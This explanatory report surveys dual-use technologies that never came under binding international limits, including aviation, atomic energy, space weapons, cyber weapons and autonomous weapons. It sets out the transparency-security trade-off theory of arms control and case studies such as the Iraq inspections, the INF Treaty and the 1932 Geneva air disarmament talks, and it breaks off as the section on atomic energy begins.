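# Dangerous dual-use technologies that were never brought under international agreement

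## What counts as a dangerous technology without an international agreement?

A dual-use technology is one with both civil and military (or otherwise harmful) uses. Aircraft can carry passengers or bombs. A nuclear reactor can supply electricity and also produce plutonium for weapons, and the tools that a bank's security staff use to test their own network can be used to break into someone else's. Governments have repeatedly tried to limit such technologies by international agreement, with mixed results. They banned chemical weapons while keeping a chemical industry, but failed to put aviation or atomic energy under international control before 1950. Since then they have failed to agree on a general ban on weapons in space or on inspections for biological weapons. They have also failed to agree on limits for cyber weapons, for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and for autonomous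 weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The same question of whether governments can agree on limits now arises for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Treaties, norms and checking

Whether a technology lacks an agreement depends partly on what counts as an agreement. A binding agreement is a treaty or protocol (a supplementary treaty) that creates legal obligations for the states that join it. Negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, and each state then ratifies it under its own constitution. The treaty enters into force only when enough states have ratified it. Many states may sign a treaty long before enough of them ratify it. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024. Two years later, 96 countries had signed it and three had ratified it, out of the forty ratifications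 it needs, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026).

A voluntary norm is a rule of conduct that states endorse without a legal obligation to follow it. A government that ignores one may suffer diplomatically, but it has broken no treaty. Most of what states have agreed about their behaviour in cyberspace consists of voluntary norms. The UN now has a permanent forum on the subject, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. Delegates spent part of the session on voluntary norms and how to implement them, according to the meeting summaries in *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (ICTs are information and communications technologies), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

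Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply, through means such as satellite photographs, seismic stations, declarations and factory inspections. It need not catch every violation. In *Why Arms Control?*, Wolfsthal (2020) draws on experience as a White House arms control official to argue that good agreements are designed on the assumption that the other side may cheat. Verification then has to reveal a violation early enough for the injured party to respond before the cheater gains a real military advantage. A treaty can be binding without any verification, and the standard example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC).

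### Research, testing, possession and use

An agreement can limit research into a technology or its testing, possession or use. States have often accepted one of these limits while refusing another. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but allowed governments to stockpile them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans test explosions but does not require states to give up existing warheads. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The later Chemical Weapons Convention bans the same activities for chemical weapons, as well as their use.

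Limits on research are much rarer. Even the BWC's prohibitions begin at development, and the treaty allows work with dangerous organisms for protective or other peaceful purposes. It therefore does not forbid a laboratory from making a virus more transmissible to study how pandemics start.

An agreement that everyone keeps can also fail because it limits the wrong thing. SALT I, the first US–Soviet strategic arms accord, capped the number of missile launchers but not the number of separately targeted warheads on each missile. Wolfsthal notes that the launcher limits did little to hold back a massive growth in deliverable warheads.

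### Four ways to end up without a treaty

In some cases states never negotiated a text, and experiments that make pathogens more dangerous are the clearest example. In others, governments proposed a treaty but other states declined to negotiate on it, as happened to the draft treaty against weapons in space that Russia and China submitted in 2008. Negotiations can also collapse near the end. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention after more than six years of talks. States can also abandon a treaty after concluding it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, and later to one, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

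The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. For example, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but still have not begun negotiating a treaty text.

A draft treaty that was formally proposed is also weaker evidence of a missed opportunity than it looks. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a historical and theoretical essay, distinguishes three aims that governments pursue in arms control talks: disarmament, stability (limiting the weapons that most reward striking first) and advantage over a rival. One agreement can serve several of these aims. The naval agreements between the world wars were meant to promote stability, but they also held Japan to six-tenths of the naval strength of the United States and Britain. Some failed drafts would have restricted the other side more than their sponsors, who may not have expected them to pass.

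### Where states negotiate, and who can say no

Most of the talks took place in a handful of forums with very different voting rules.

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 member states, including the nuclear powers. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Conference and its predecessors negotiated the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test ban. The Conference follows the consensus rule, so it adopts a decision only if no participating state objects. The rules of procedure of the Conference on Disarmament (2022) apply this rule to every decision and require members to adopt a new agenda and programme of work each year, so one objection can stop a negotiation before it begins. The Conference has held no substantive negotiations since its work on the test ban in 1996, although preventing an arms race in outer space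 has stayed on its agenda throughout.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, as Ziegler noted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The parties decide by consensus and adopted their most recent protocol in 2003.

Consensus is a looser standard than unanimity. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, by UN disarmament officials Ebo and Prizeman (2026), defines it as the absence of a formal objection, so a state can dislike parts of a text and still let it through. In July 2025, for instance, the United States dissociated itself from passages on gender and the UN's development goals in a report on cyber security but did not block the report. When one delegation does object, others that share its view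 can stay quiet and let it take the blame, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how many states are opposed.

Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote, and no state has a veto. Under the United Nations Charter, a recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. But the Assembly can only make recommendations. Even if it adopts the text of a treaty and opens it for signature, the treaty binds only the states that choose to join.

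By contrast, Security Council decisions bind every UN member. Passing one takes nine of fifteen votes, with none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voting against. A permanent member that doesn't fully support a resolution can abstain and let it pass. All five have used the veto, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*. Fewer states can block a decision in the Council than in the CCW, where any of the 128 parties can do so. The Charter also made the Council responsible for planning a system to regulate armaments, but the Council has never put one in place.

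On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution urging the CCW to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 in favour and five against, with nine abstentions, and Russia and the United States voted against it (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Three weeks later, the CCW's own conference took up the same question under its consensus rule. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of undecided legal status (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

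Mexico, among others, has argued that the consensus rule in effect gives a few states a veto, and supporters of a treaty have several times bypassed it. When North Korea, Iran and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its backers took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. States that had lost patience with the CCW negotiated bans on landmines and cluster munitions outside it.

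But going around the rule does not win over the states that object. A conference that allowed voting adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 by 122 votes to 1, and no nuclear-armed state took part. France objected that the treaty would not lead anyone to dismantle a weapon, which is self-serving from a nuclear power but hard to fault as a prediction. Ebo and Prizeman sensibly suggest that majority procedures could plausibly win broad endorsement for humanitarian rules on conduct in war, but that limits on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. Changing the voting rule can produce a treaty text without the main possessors, which is worth having for some purposes and close to worthless for others.

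### Why "never governed" is rarely the whole truth

Every weapon is subject to some international law. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territory or independence, whatever the means. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that this law applies to all weapons, including future ones, so a state that crashes a hospital's computers in wartime cannot use the lack of a cyber treaty as a defense.

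General law of this kind governs conduct, though. It does little to regulate who may build or own a weapon, and it barely covers laboratory accidents in peacetime.

Treaties also partly cover several of the technologies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not conventional ones. The BWC bans an entire class of weapon and lacks only a means of checking compliance. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes a working group in which states were still discussing compliance and verification in August 2026, with five negotiating days left to finish its report. The cybercrime convention, if it ever enters into force, will cover criminals but not military operations.

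In all seven cases, governments or others seriously proposed an international limit on the most dangerous part of the technology, but no such limit binds the states that matter most. Other laws may still apply to the technology.

| Technology | Proposed limit | First serious proposal | Legal position, December 2026 | What exists instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Abolition of bombers; international control of civil aviation | 1932, at the League of Nations' World Disarmament Conference | No general ban on bombers and no international control | Law of armed conflict on bombardment; the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation |
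| Atomic energy | An international authority over dangerous nuclear activities; no national bombs | 1946, in American plans for the new UN Atomic Energy Commission | No such authority; the 2017 prohibition treaty binds no nuclear-armed state | The Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspections of civil nuclear material |
| Weapons in space | A ban on all weapons in orbit; later also on attacks against satellites | 1981, in a Soviet draft treaty | Weapons of mass destruction banned from orbit; no general ban on other weapons | The Outer Space Treaty; voluntary pledges against destructive anti-satellite tests |
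| Inspections for biological weapons | A binding protocol with declarations and site visits | 1994, when BWC parties set up a group to draft measures | Weapons banned; no inspection system | Yearly exchanges of information; a working group reporting to the 2027 review conference |
| Cyber weapons | A treaty limiting hostile state operations | 1998, when Russia brought the subject to the General Assembly | No treaty on cyber weapons; the cybercrime convention is not in force | Voluntary norms; the UN Global Mechanism |
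| Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous | International limits or oversight | 2012, after experiments with H5N1 bird flu | No treaty specific to such experiments; the BWC bans work for hostile purposes | National rules; guidance from the World Health Organization |
| Autonomous weapons | A protocol banning some systems and regulating others | 2013, with calls for a ban or moratorium and a CCW decision to hold talks | No specific treaty and no mandate to negotiate one | General law of armed conflict; CCW work on an "instrument" of undecided status |

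## Why do rival states so rarely agree to limit a technology?

If two rivals each build a hundred bombers, the balance of power between them is roughly the same as if neither had built any, but both have spent the money. An agreement could have saved them that money, yet governments mostly arm without one. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, or 2.2% of everything it produced. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats this as the same kind of puzzle as war, because in both cases states could have negotiated the outcome and avoided great expense or destruction.

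"Rare" needs some qualification. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The total includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on losers, as at Versailles in 1919.

Coe and Vaynman argue that rival states rarely agree to limit a technology because monitoring good enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that weaken the state under inspection. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. A government that wants a deal can let in the other side's inspectors, and if they may go anywhere at any time, they will catch cheating at once, so the two sides don't need to trust each other. Fear of cheating therefore blocks a deal only if something also rules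 out adequate monitoring. Expense is rarely the reason, because inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race.

### How a deal can hold without inspections

The model has two states, A and B, which dispute something of value, such as territory or influence. In each period, A either offers B a share of the disputed stakes or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. If B accepts the offer, it then secretly decides whether to invest in new weapons. If an investment fails, B has to try again. Once one succeeds, everyone can see the new weapons and A has to offer B better terms. Until then, A may or may not detect the attempt. In the basic model, A can miss a real programme but never suspects one that does not exist.

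Without a deal, state B arms, and its rival A either tolerates this or responds with an arms race or war. B also refuses inspections because they would leave it worse off in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their paper's online appendix. B's refusal is not meant to hide its programme, which A already assumes exists.

Under a deal, B agrees not to arm and A offers more generous terms in return. If A catches B cheating, the generous terms end and the two sides go back to arming or fighting. Suppose that A relies entirely on its own spies and satellites. A deal is then possible if, and only if,

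δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period's payoffs relative to this period's | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of secret investment produces the new weapons | 0.2 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | 0.1 |
| S | Surplus: what the two sides together save by avoiding arming and conflict | 2 |
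| k | B's cost of investing for one period | 0.2 |
| W | What B can expect once it has the new weapons | 7 |
| V | What B can expect if A catches it and the deal collapses | 2 |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. It equals the chance of success times the gain from new weapons, discounted because the gain comes a period later, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. The most A can offer B for complying is the whole surplus, because A would do better without the deal if it offered more. B loses that reward if the investment succeeds and A sees the weapons, which has probability λ, or if the investment fails but A detects it, which has probability τ(1 − λ).

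The numbers are illustrative. With a δ of 0.9, disputed stakes worth 1 in each period are worth 10 over all future periods. In a conflict, A could expect 6 and B could expect 2. The conflict would destroy the remaining 2, the surplus that a deal would save. B's temptation is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.70. Its expected loss from cheating is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) × 2, or about 0.50. B would therefore cheat, and because A knows this, they make no deal. A deal becomes possible once τ reaches about 0.24, which means A needs to catch only about one unsuccessful attempt in four.

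The required chance of detection rises steeply when both states can arm. The appendix includes a version of the model for this case, in which a single surplus has to deter both from cheating. If each had the same temptation as B in the example, each would need about a 0.72 chance of detecting the other's failed attempts.

Three predictions follow. A country with an advanced nuclear industry needs closer watching than one whose industry is new, because a secret weapons programme there would succeed sooner (a higher λ). A limit of a hundred warheads is easier to police than a complete ban, since a few hidden warheads matter far less to a state that already faces a hundred. States should find warships easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a warship is large and looks different from a merchant ship, so τ is already high without inspections.

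### When inspectors learn too much

If spies and satellites are not good enough, inspections can raise τ. Suppose first that inspectors learn whether B is arming and nothing else of military use. Coe and Vaynman show that some level of inspection would then always make a deal possible, however much B stood to gain by cheating. With perfect monitoring, A would immediately detect B arming and respond, just as it would have without a deal, so A risks nothing by signing.

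This result depends on the assumption that periods are short, so that B cannot get far before A reacts. Without that assumption, the argument can fail. If λ in the example were 0.6, the expected loss even under certain detection would be only 1.80, less than the temptation of 2.50, and A would do better to act before B started. If a state could build a weapon faster than its rival could respond, detecting the cheating might not be enough.

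In practice, inspectors learn other things too. They may find out where B keeps its forces or how badly it has maintained them, and A could use this in a war or an arms race. A deal with inspections must therefore meet two requirements.

The transparency requirement is the inequality above with a higher τ. S and V also have to be recalculated, because A can now punish cheating from a stronger position. The security requirement is that neither side gains by abandoning the deal openly. A could exploit what its inspectors have learned, and B could expel them and start arming. In the form that the appendix derives, the requirement is

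Wₐ + λW + (1 − λ)V − k/δ ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Wₐ is what A can expect from a conflict that begins while its inspectors are in place, assuming that inspections have improved its prospects. The other terms on the left are what B can expect from expelling the inspectors and investing in weapons, so V keeps its original value of 2. The right-hand side is the total value of the stakes, which is 10 in the example. The terms for B come to about 2.8, so the deal holds only if Wₐ is at most about 7.2.

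Now suppose that inspections raising τ from 0.1 to 0.5 would also shift 2 units of conflict value from B to A, and that weaker inspections would shift proportionately less. τ would have to be at least 0.46 to deter secret cheating, but no higher than 0.34 to keep A from exploiting what its inspectors learn. No level of inspection meets both requirements, even though both states would prefer a deal to a conflict. If the same inspections shifted only half a unit, any τ above about 0.26 would meet both.

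Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to civil products, because inspectors then have to visit more places and look more closely. The trade-off also depends on what else is at those places. Checking a ban on producing nuclear material means visiting a few large reactors and enrichment plants. Checking only that nobody turns such material into warheads could mean searching many military bases, since the work is small in scale and can pass for ordinary explosives testing. Openness also matters, because a country with a free press and privately owned factories has fewer secrets for inspectors to come across than one where the army runs the plants and helps to keep the government in power.

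### Inspections in Iraq

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three competitions: Iraq against the United States from 1990 to 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the two superpowers during the Cold War. They show that a severe trade-off arose at some point in each one. By their calculation, these arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, though that figure measures the size of the races, not how much spending the trade-off caused.

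By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and inspectors had very little left to find, though the government planned to resume the programmes once international sanctions ended. American intelligence could not establish from outside that they had stopped. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. After that, analysts could explain any lack of evidence as skilful concealment. Their conclusion in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons rested almost entirely on presumption.

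Thorough inspections could have settled whether Iraq was hiding weapons, but the sites UN inspectors most needed to see were also important to Saddam's personal security. The Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The presidential palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and Saddam lived in them. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow the regime, and the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Captured recordings show Saddam and senior officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to Saddam's security. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

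Many postwar accounts instead attributed Iraq's behaviour to Saddam's wish to make Iran believe that Iraq still had the weapons, although Coe and Vaynman cite later research in Iraqi records that found no support for this. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, puts more weight on the incentives that sanctions created, since neither further disclosure nor continued denial was likely to get them lifted. The leadership also had persistent trouble getting subordinates to carry out its wishes. If this account of the incentives is right, a safer kind of inspection might not have been enough, because Iraq would have gained so little by accepting it.

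Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war. This is too confident, because it assumes that Washington wanted Saddam gone mainly because of the weapons and would have left him in power if he had disarmed. Their narrower claim, that Iraq had reasons to obstruct inspectors even with no weapons to hide, is well supported.

### The Cold War record

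American and Soviet officials understood the trade-off early on. A 1951 CIA estimate called the aims of protecting American secrets and forcing Soviet disclosure "largely contradictory". The Soviet Union raised the same difficulty in a disarmament proposal to the UN in 1959, and it treated compulsory inspections for a nuclear test ban as a cover for espionage. The treaty the two sides signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left out underground tests, for which they could not agree how to check compliance. Soviet leaders did accept inspection in Antarctica in 1959, where it put none of their other military capabilities at risk.

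Improved spying made some deals possible. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want such inspections at their own factories either. By SALT I in 1972, the United States could count missile silos by satellite and no longer insisted on inspections. But satellites could not show the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers, which let warhead numbers grow. Better spying was not the only difference between the two negotiations. As Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, a freeze in 1964 would also have fixed the Soviet Union in second place.

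Satellites alone could not verify compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because the class of land-based missiles it abolished travelled on mobile launchers and could move at night. The United States first called for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Critics inside the government nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory, and the CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

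The Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 missile in the same plant as the permitted SS-25, and the two had identical first stages. American engineers helped inspectors tell them apart by devising an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister. It could identify a banned missile while revealing little about the permitted ones.

The other part was political. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. In an August 1986 Politburo debate about inspecting conventional forces, the chief of the General Staff warned that foreigners would "see all that shame" in the Soviet divisions in Europe, but the political members outvoted him.

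Coe and Vaynman count this as a change in the perceived trade-off, from severe to mild, but Soviet factories held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983. If severity depends on leaders' beliefs, and those beliefs depend partly on who is in power, the theory is harder to separate from an explanation based on domestic politics. Public negotiating positions are also unreliable evidence. According to the appendix, American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, counting on the Soviet Union to refuse.

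Negotiators have other ways to reduce the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state was complying, but both sides would have to trust it, and the CIA's use of the UN teams in Iraq gave governments good reason not to. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have identified targets for a future attack. Critics objected to this exclusion, but Iran might have refused a deal that covered the bases.

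### Telling military uses from civil ones

Nearly every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use alone cannot explain why states manage to limit some technologies and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) identifies two properties of a technology that affect how hard the trade-off is to overcome.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civil use. It depends on physical appearance, how differently states develop and deploy the two versions, and how fast they can convert one into the other. When distinguishability is low, a state has to monitor more closely to be sure its rival is complying.

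Integration is how deeply a technology is built into a state's armed forces and its civil economy. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by how many tasks the technology performs and how little it costs to spread. High integration makes each inspection more dangerous for the state being inspected. An inspector who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones will also learn about the country's capacity to make every other kind, and some trade secrets.

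| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Agreements with limited inspections or none: warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| **Low distinguishability** | Agreements possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology | Agreements fail: cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology since about 1970 |

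Nuclear technology shows why it matters whether rivals can tell military from civilian use, and whether inspections would expose other military secrets. The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb, so a rival government cannot tell from a distance which one it is making. But an inspector inside the plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. When West German officials considered inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage against their nuclear firms, not about exposing the rest of their defences.

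Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration the "dead zone". For technologies in this zone, states need intrusive inspections to detect cheating, but allowing them is too risky. To test the idea, Vaynman and Volpe listed all 24 technologies that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They rated each one high or low on both properties and wrote 29 case studies, because some technologies changed category over time. Five fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, and space technology since 1970. The only agreement covering any of the five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone too.

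The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five cases. The researchers also rated the technologies themselves, knowing how each negotiation had ended, and had to decide when a technology moved from one category to another. They left out components such as microprocessors and supporting technologies such as communications. This was the fairer choice, because most of these would have fallen in the dead zone and made the theory look stronger, when governments have had little reason to limit them anyway.

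Their account of long-range missiles also differs from the one in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. American satellites had already found the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, but analysts could not tell space rockets from missiles because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites. On this account, the missiles had become easier to recognise, regardless of any improvement in the satellites. Both changes probably helped, and comparing 1964 with 1972 cannot show which mattered more.

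### Do governments want a deal at all?

Some earlier scholars blamed most failures of arms control on domestic politics, especially the opposition of American hawks. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks and doves mainly disagreed about how much monitoring would deter cheating. Without the trade-off, a government could have satisfied its hawks by adopting as much monitoring as they demanded. This is a good answer to people who sincerely worry about cheating, but not to those who object to any concession. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) finds it hard to imagine a US president reaching an agreement without a significant faction in Congress opposing it because it makes concessions.

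A government may also refuse limits because it expects to win the race. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it with as little arming as possible, through a treaty that fixes the ratio in its favour. The interwar naval treaties set such a ratio against Japan. But such a treaty requires the weaker side to accept that it would have lost the race. In the model it always does, because both states know everything except whether B is secretly arming. Real governments often disagree about who would win. Suppose that A in the example expects 6 from a conflict, while B expects 5 instead of 2. Together they would demand at least 11 from stakes worth 10, and inspecting B's weapons programme would not help if they still disagreed. The theory's largest gap is that it leaves out this kind of disagreement, which matters most for new technologies whose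 military value is untested.

The wish to keep an existing advantage also makes agreement less likely. During the Cold War, the United States preferred limits on the kinds of weapon in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Coe and Vaynman accept this but do not think it explains why agreements of any kind are so rare, because each side could in principle give up an advantage if the other did the same.

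Uncertainty about what a technology will eventually do can also make states reluctant to commit to limits. But Vaynman and Volpe point out that flexible treaty terms can allow for surprises, and that states have failed to limit some weapons they understood well.

Weisiger's main argument is that before anyone discusses inspections, leaders have to think that failing to agree would be harmful. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 convinced American and Soviet leaders of this, and nothing comparable has happened since. The longer nuclear weapons go unused, the harder it becomes to create the same concern. Leaders also fear looking too eager, because the other side may then demand concessions in return for its cooperation. A Russian official who wants to revive arms control, for example, has to overcome colleagues who would rather save it as a bargaining chip over Ukraine. Weisiger makes this argument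 briefly and does not test it against a set of cases, but it covers something that Coe and Vaynman's model assumes, which is that both sides are always ready to accept a deal that leaves them better off.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role than the earlier paper did. Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a rival state can make an agreement more likely because it makes the rival harder to predict. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat does not bother to negotiate. If a new leader or a political crisis moves that estimate closer to 50%, a deal with heavy monitoring becomes worth trying. Vaynman calls this "risking". In the opposite case, "hedging", states that used to rely on informal restraint become less sure of each other and sign a formal agreement with light monitoring.

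Vaynman thinks that uncertainty about each other's politics probably helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach the INF Treaty. In late 1986 Soviet advisers were trying to work out what President Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in Congress meant for American policy, while American officials were arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. But political upheaval is much more common than arms control, so it better explains when rivals reach a deal than why most of them never do.

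## Why did plans for international control of aviation and atomic energy fail?

Governments have twice discussed removing a whole technology, including its civilian uses, from national control. They discussed aviation at Geneva from 1932 to 1934 and atomic energy at the United Nations from 1946.

An earlier, more modest attempt to restrain aircraft came in the winter of 1922–23, when a commission of jurists from six countries met at The Hague and drafted rules of air warfare. The rules would have banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets, such as barracks and arms factories, but they would not have limited the number of bombers. Governments never adopted the rules as a treaty.

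Many people in Britain doubted that any restraint would survive the first days of a war. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) describes the widespread belief in a "knock-out blow", in which hundreds or thousands of bombers would attack London and other cities and force a surrender within days or weeks. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister then back in government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". In the same speech he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing all air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

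### The convertible airliner

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, and France proposed placing bombers and civil aviation at the disposal of the League of Nations or another international authority. Delegates could not leave out civil aviation because, according to the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), arming a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. The conference's Air Commission had therefore agreed that any limit on air forces depended on stopping governments from using civil aircraft in war. Ten years earlier P.R.C. Groves, a British brigadier-general who did much to popularise the idea of a knock-out blow from the air, had urged the British government to subsidise airlines so that they could supply a bomber fleet in wartime.

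Disarmament would also have made airliners more dangerous. A few dozen converted airliners would matter little against an air force of several hundred bombers. But if every country scrapped its bombers, those airliners might decide a war, and the countries with the biggest airlines would have the advantage.

The Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany from having an air force. In May 1932 the German delegation proposed that the conference classify all military aviation as offensive and either abolish or internationalise it. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Air Armaments* (1932), the Air Commission rejected the proposal by 22 votes to 7 and resolved only that all air weapons could be used to some extent for attack.

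Britain proposed a much more detailed text in March 1933. Under the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933), the parties would give up bombing from the air "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". Britain, France, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States could each keep 500 military aeroplanes in service, and smaller powers could keep fewer. No military aeroplane could weigh more than three tons empty, apart from troop carriers and flying boats. A new disarmament commission would meanwhile work out how to abolish military aircraft, provided it could find an effective way to supervise civil aviation.

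The British draft itself provided only weak supervision. Governments would report their civil aircraft to the League and prohibit building them with features meant for weapons. League inspectors could examine the aircraft at any reasonable time. But an airliner without such features would pass inspection, and its owner could still load it with bombs later. The exemption for troop carriers left a similar gap. The draft made abolition depend on solving this problem but left the solution to a commission that did not yet exist.

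International ownership would have dealt with conversion more directly, and Holman describes British campaigners' plans for it. Under one, a single company, World Airways, would own every civil aircraft and aerodrome, with no more than a tenth of its staff from any one country. Philip Noel Baker, a prominent disarmament campaigner, wanted an international police force of about a thousand fighters, based in smaller countries so that no great power could seize them. It would have cost a fifth of what Europe was spending on national air forces. But somebody would have had to decide when the force should fight, and J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, objected that the League would first have to become a super-state.

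Governments also objected. The American delegate argued that his country's geographical position made control of civil aviation neither feasible nor desirable for it, according to *Regulation of Aviation*, a newspaper report from February 1933. Britain's exception for police bombing, which it was using in Iraq, caused an outcry in May, according to another newspaper report, *War from Air*. The Air Commission had already held its last session on 17 March, the day after Britain submitted its draft, as a minister told Parliament in 1936 (Hansard). Germany left the conference in October 1933.

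### What inspectors would have found

France would accept limits on air and land forces only with inspections, because it feared that Germany would otherwise rearm unnoticed. It had some reason to think inspections could work. Allied inspectors had supervised Germany's disarmament after the war, including enforcing the line between civil and military aviation, and even the French admitted that they had succeeded.

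Britain feared that inspectors would expose its military weakness. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the Admiralty warned in 1932 that this was tolerable only as long as other countries did not know. In the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack. If inspectors exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", France would have little reason to believe the promise. American officials similarly worried that inspections would show Japan how weak the defences of the Philippines were. Coe and Vaynman, who collected this evidence from government records, treat it as a severe case of the transparency–security trade-off.

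The same powers did manage to limit large warships. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 capped the ships' size, total tonnage and guns, without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and nobody could convert a merchant ship into one. The Admiralty expected to hear about any new battleship before long. Spies could miss a ship that was slightly over its permitted tonnage, but a small excess hardly mattered. This easy checking made the agreement possible. The limits held down spending on big ships for over a decade, until Japan, which no longer wanted them, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty.

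Coe and Vaynman put too much weight on inspections when they blame British resistance to them for the failure of the wider disarmament talks. Britain's 1933 draft allowed a two-thirds majority of the new commission to order an investigation on any party's territory, although regular inspections would have applied only to states that specially agreed to them. France wanted more. But the conference was also divided over Germany's demand for equal treatment, and the British draft would have left Germany with no military aircraft. Hitler had come to power in January 1933 and intended to rearm, so better inspections would have been very unlikely to keep his government in the talks.

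### Dangerous and safe uses of atomic energy

The historian Waqar Zaidi recounts in a Cambridge University Press article that internationalists who had campaigned for control of aviation turned to atomic energy after the United States revealed the atomic bomb in August 1945. Many scientists from the wartime bomb project also campaigned for international control. In December Stalin agreed to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission, so American officials had to decide what to propose to it.

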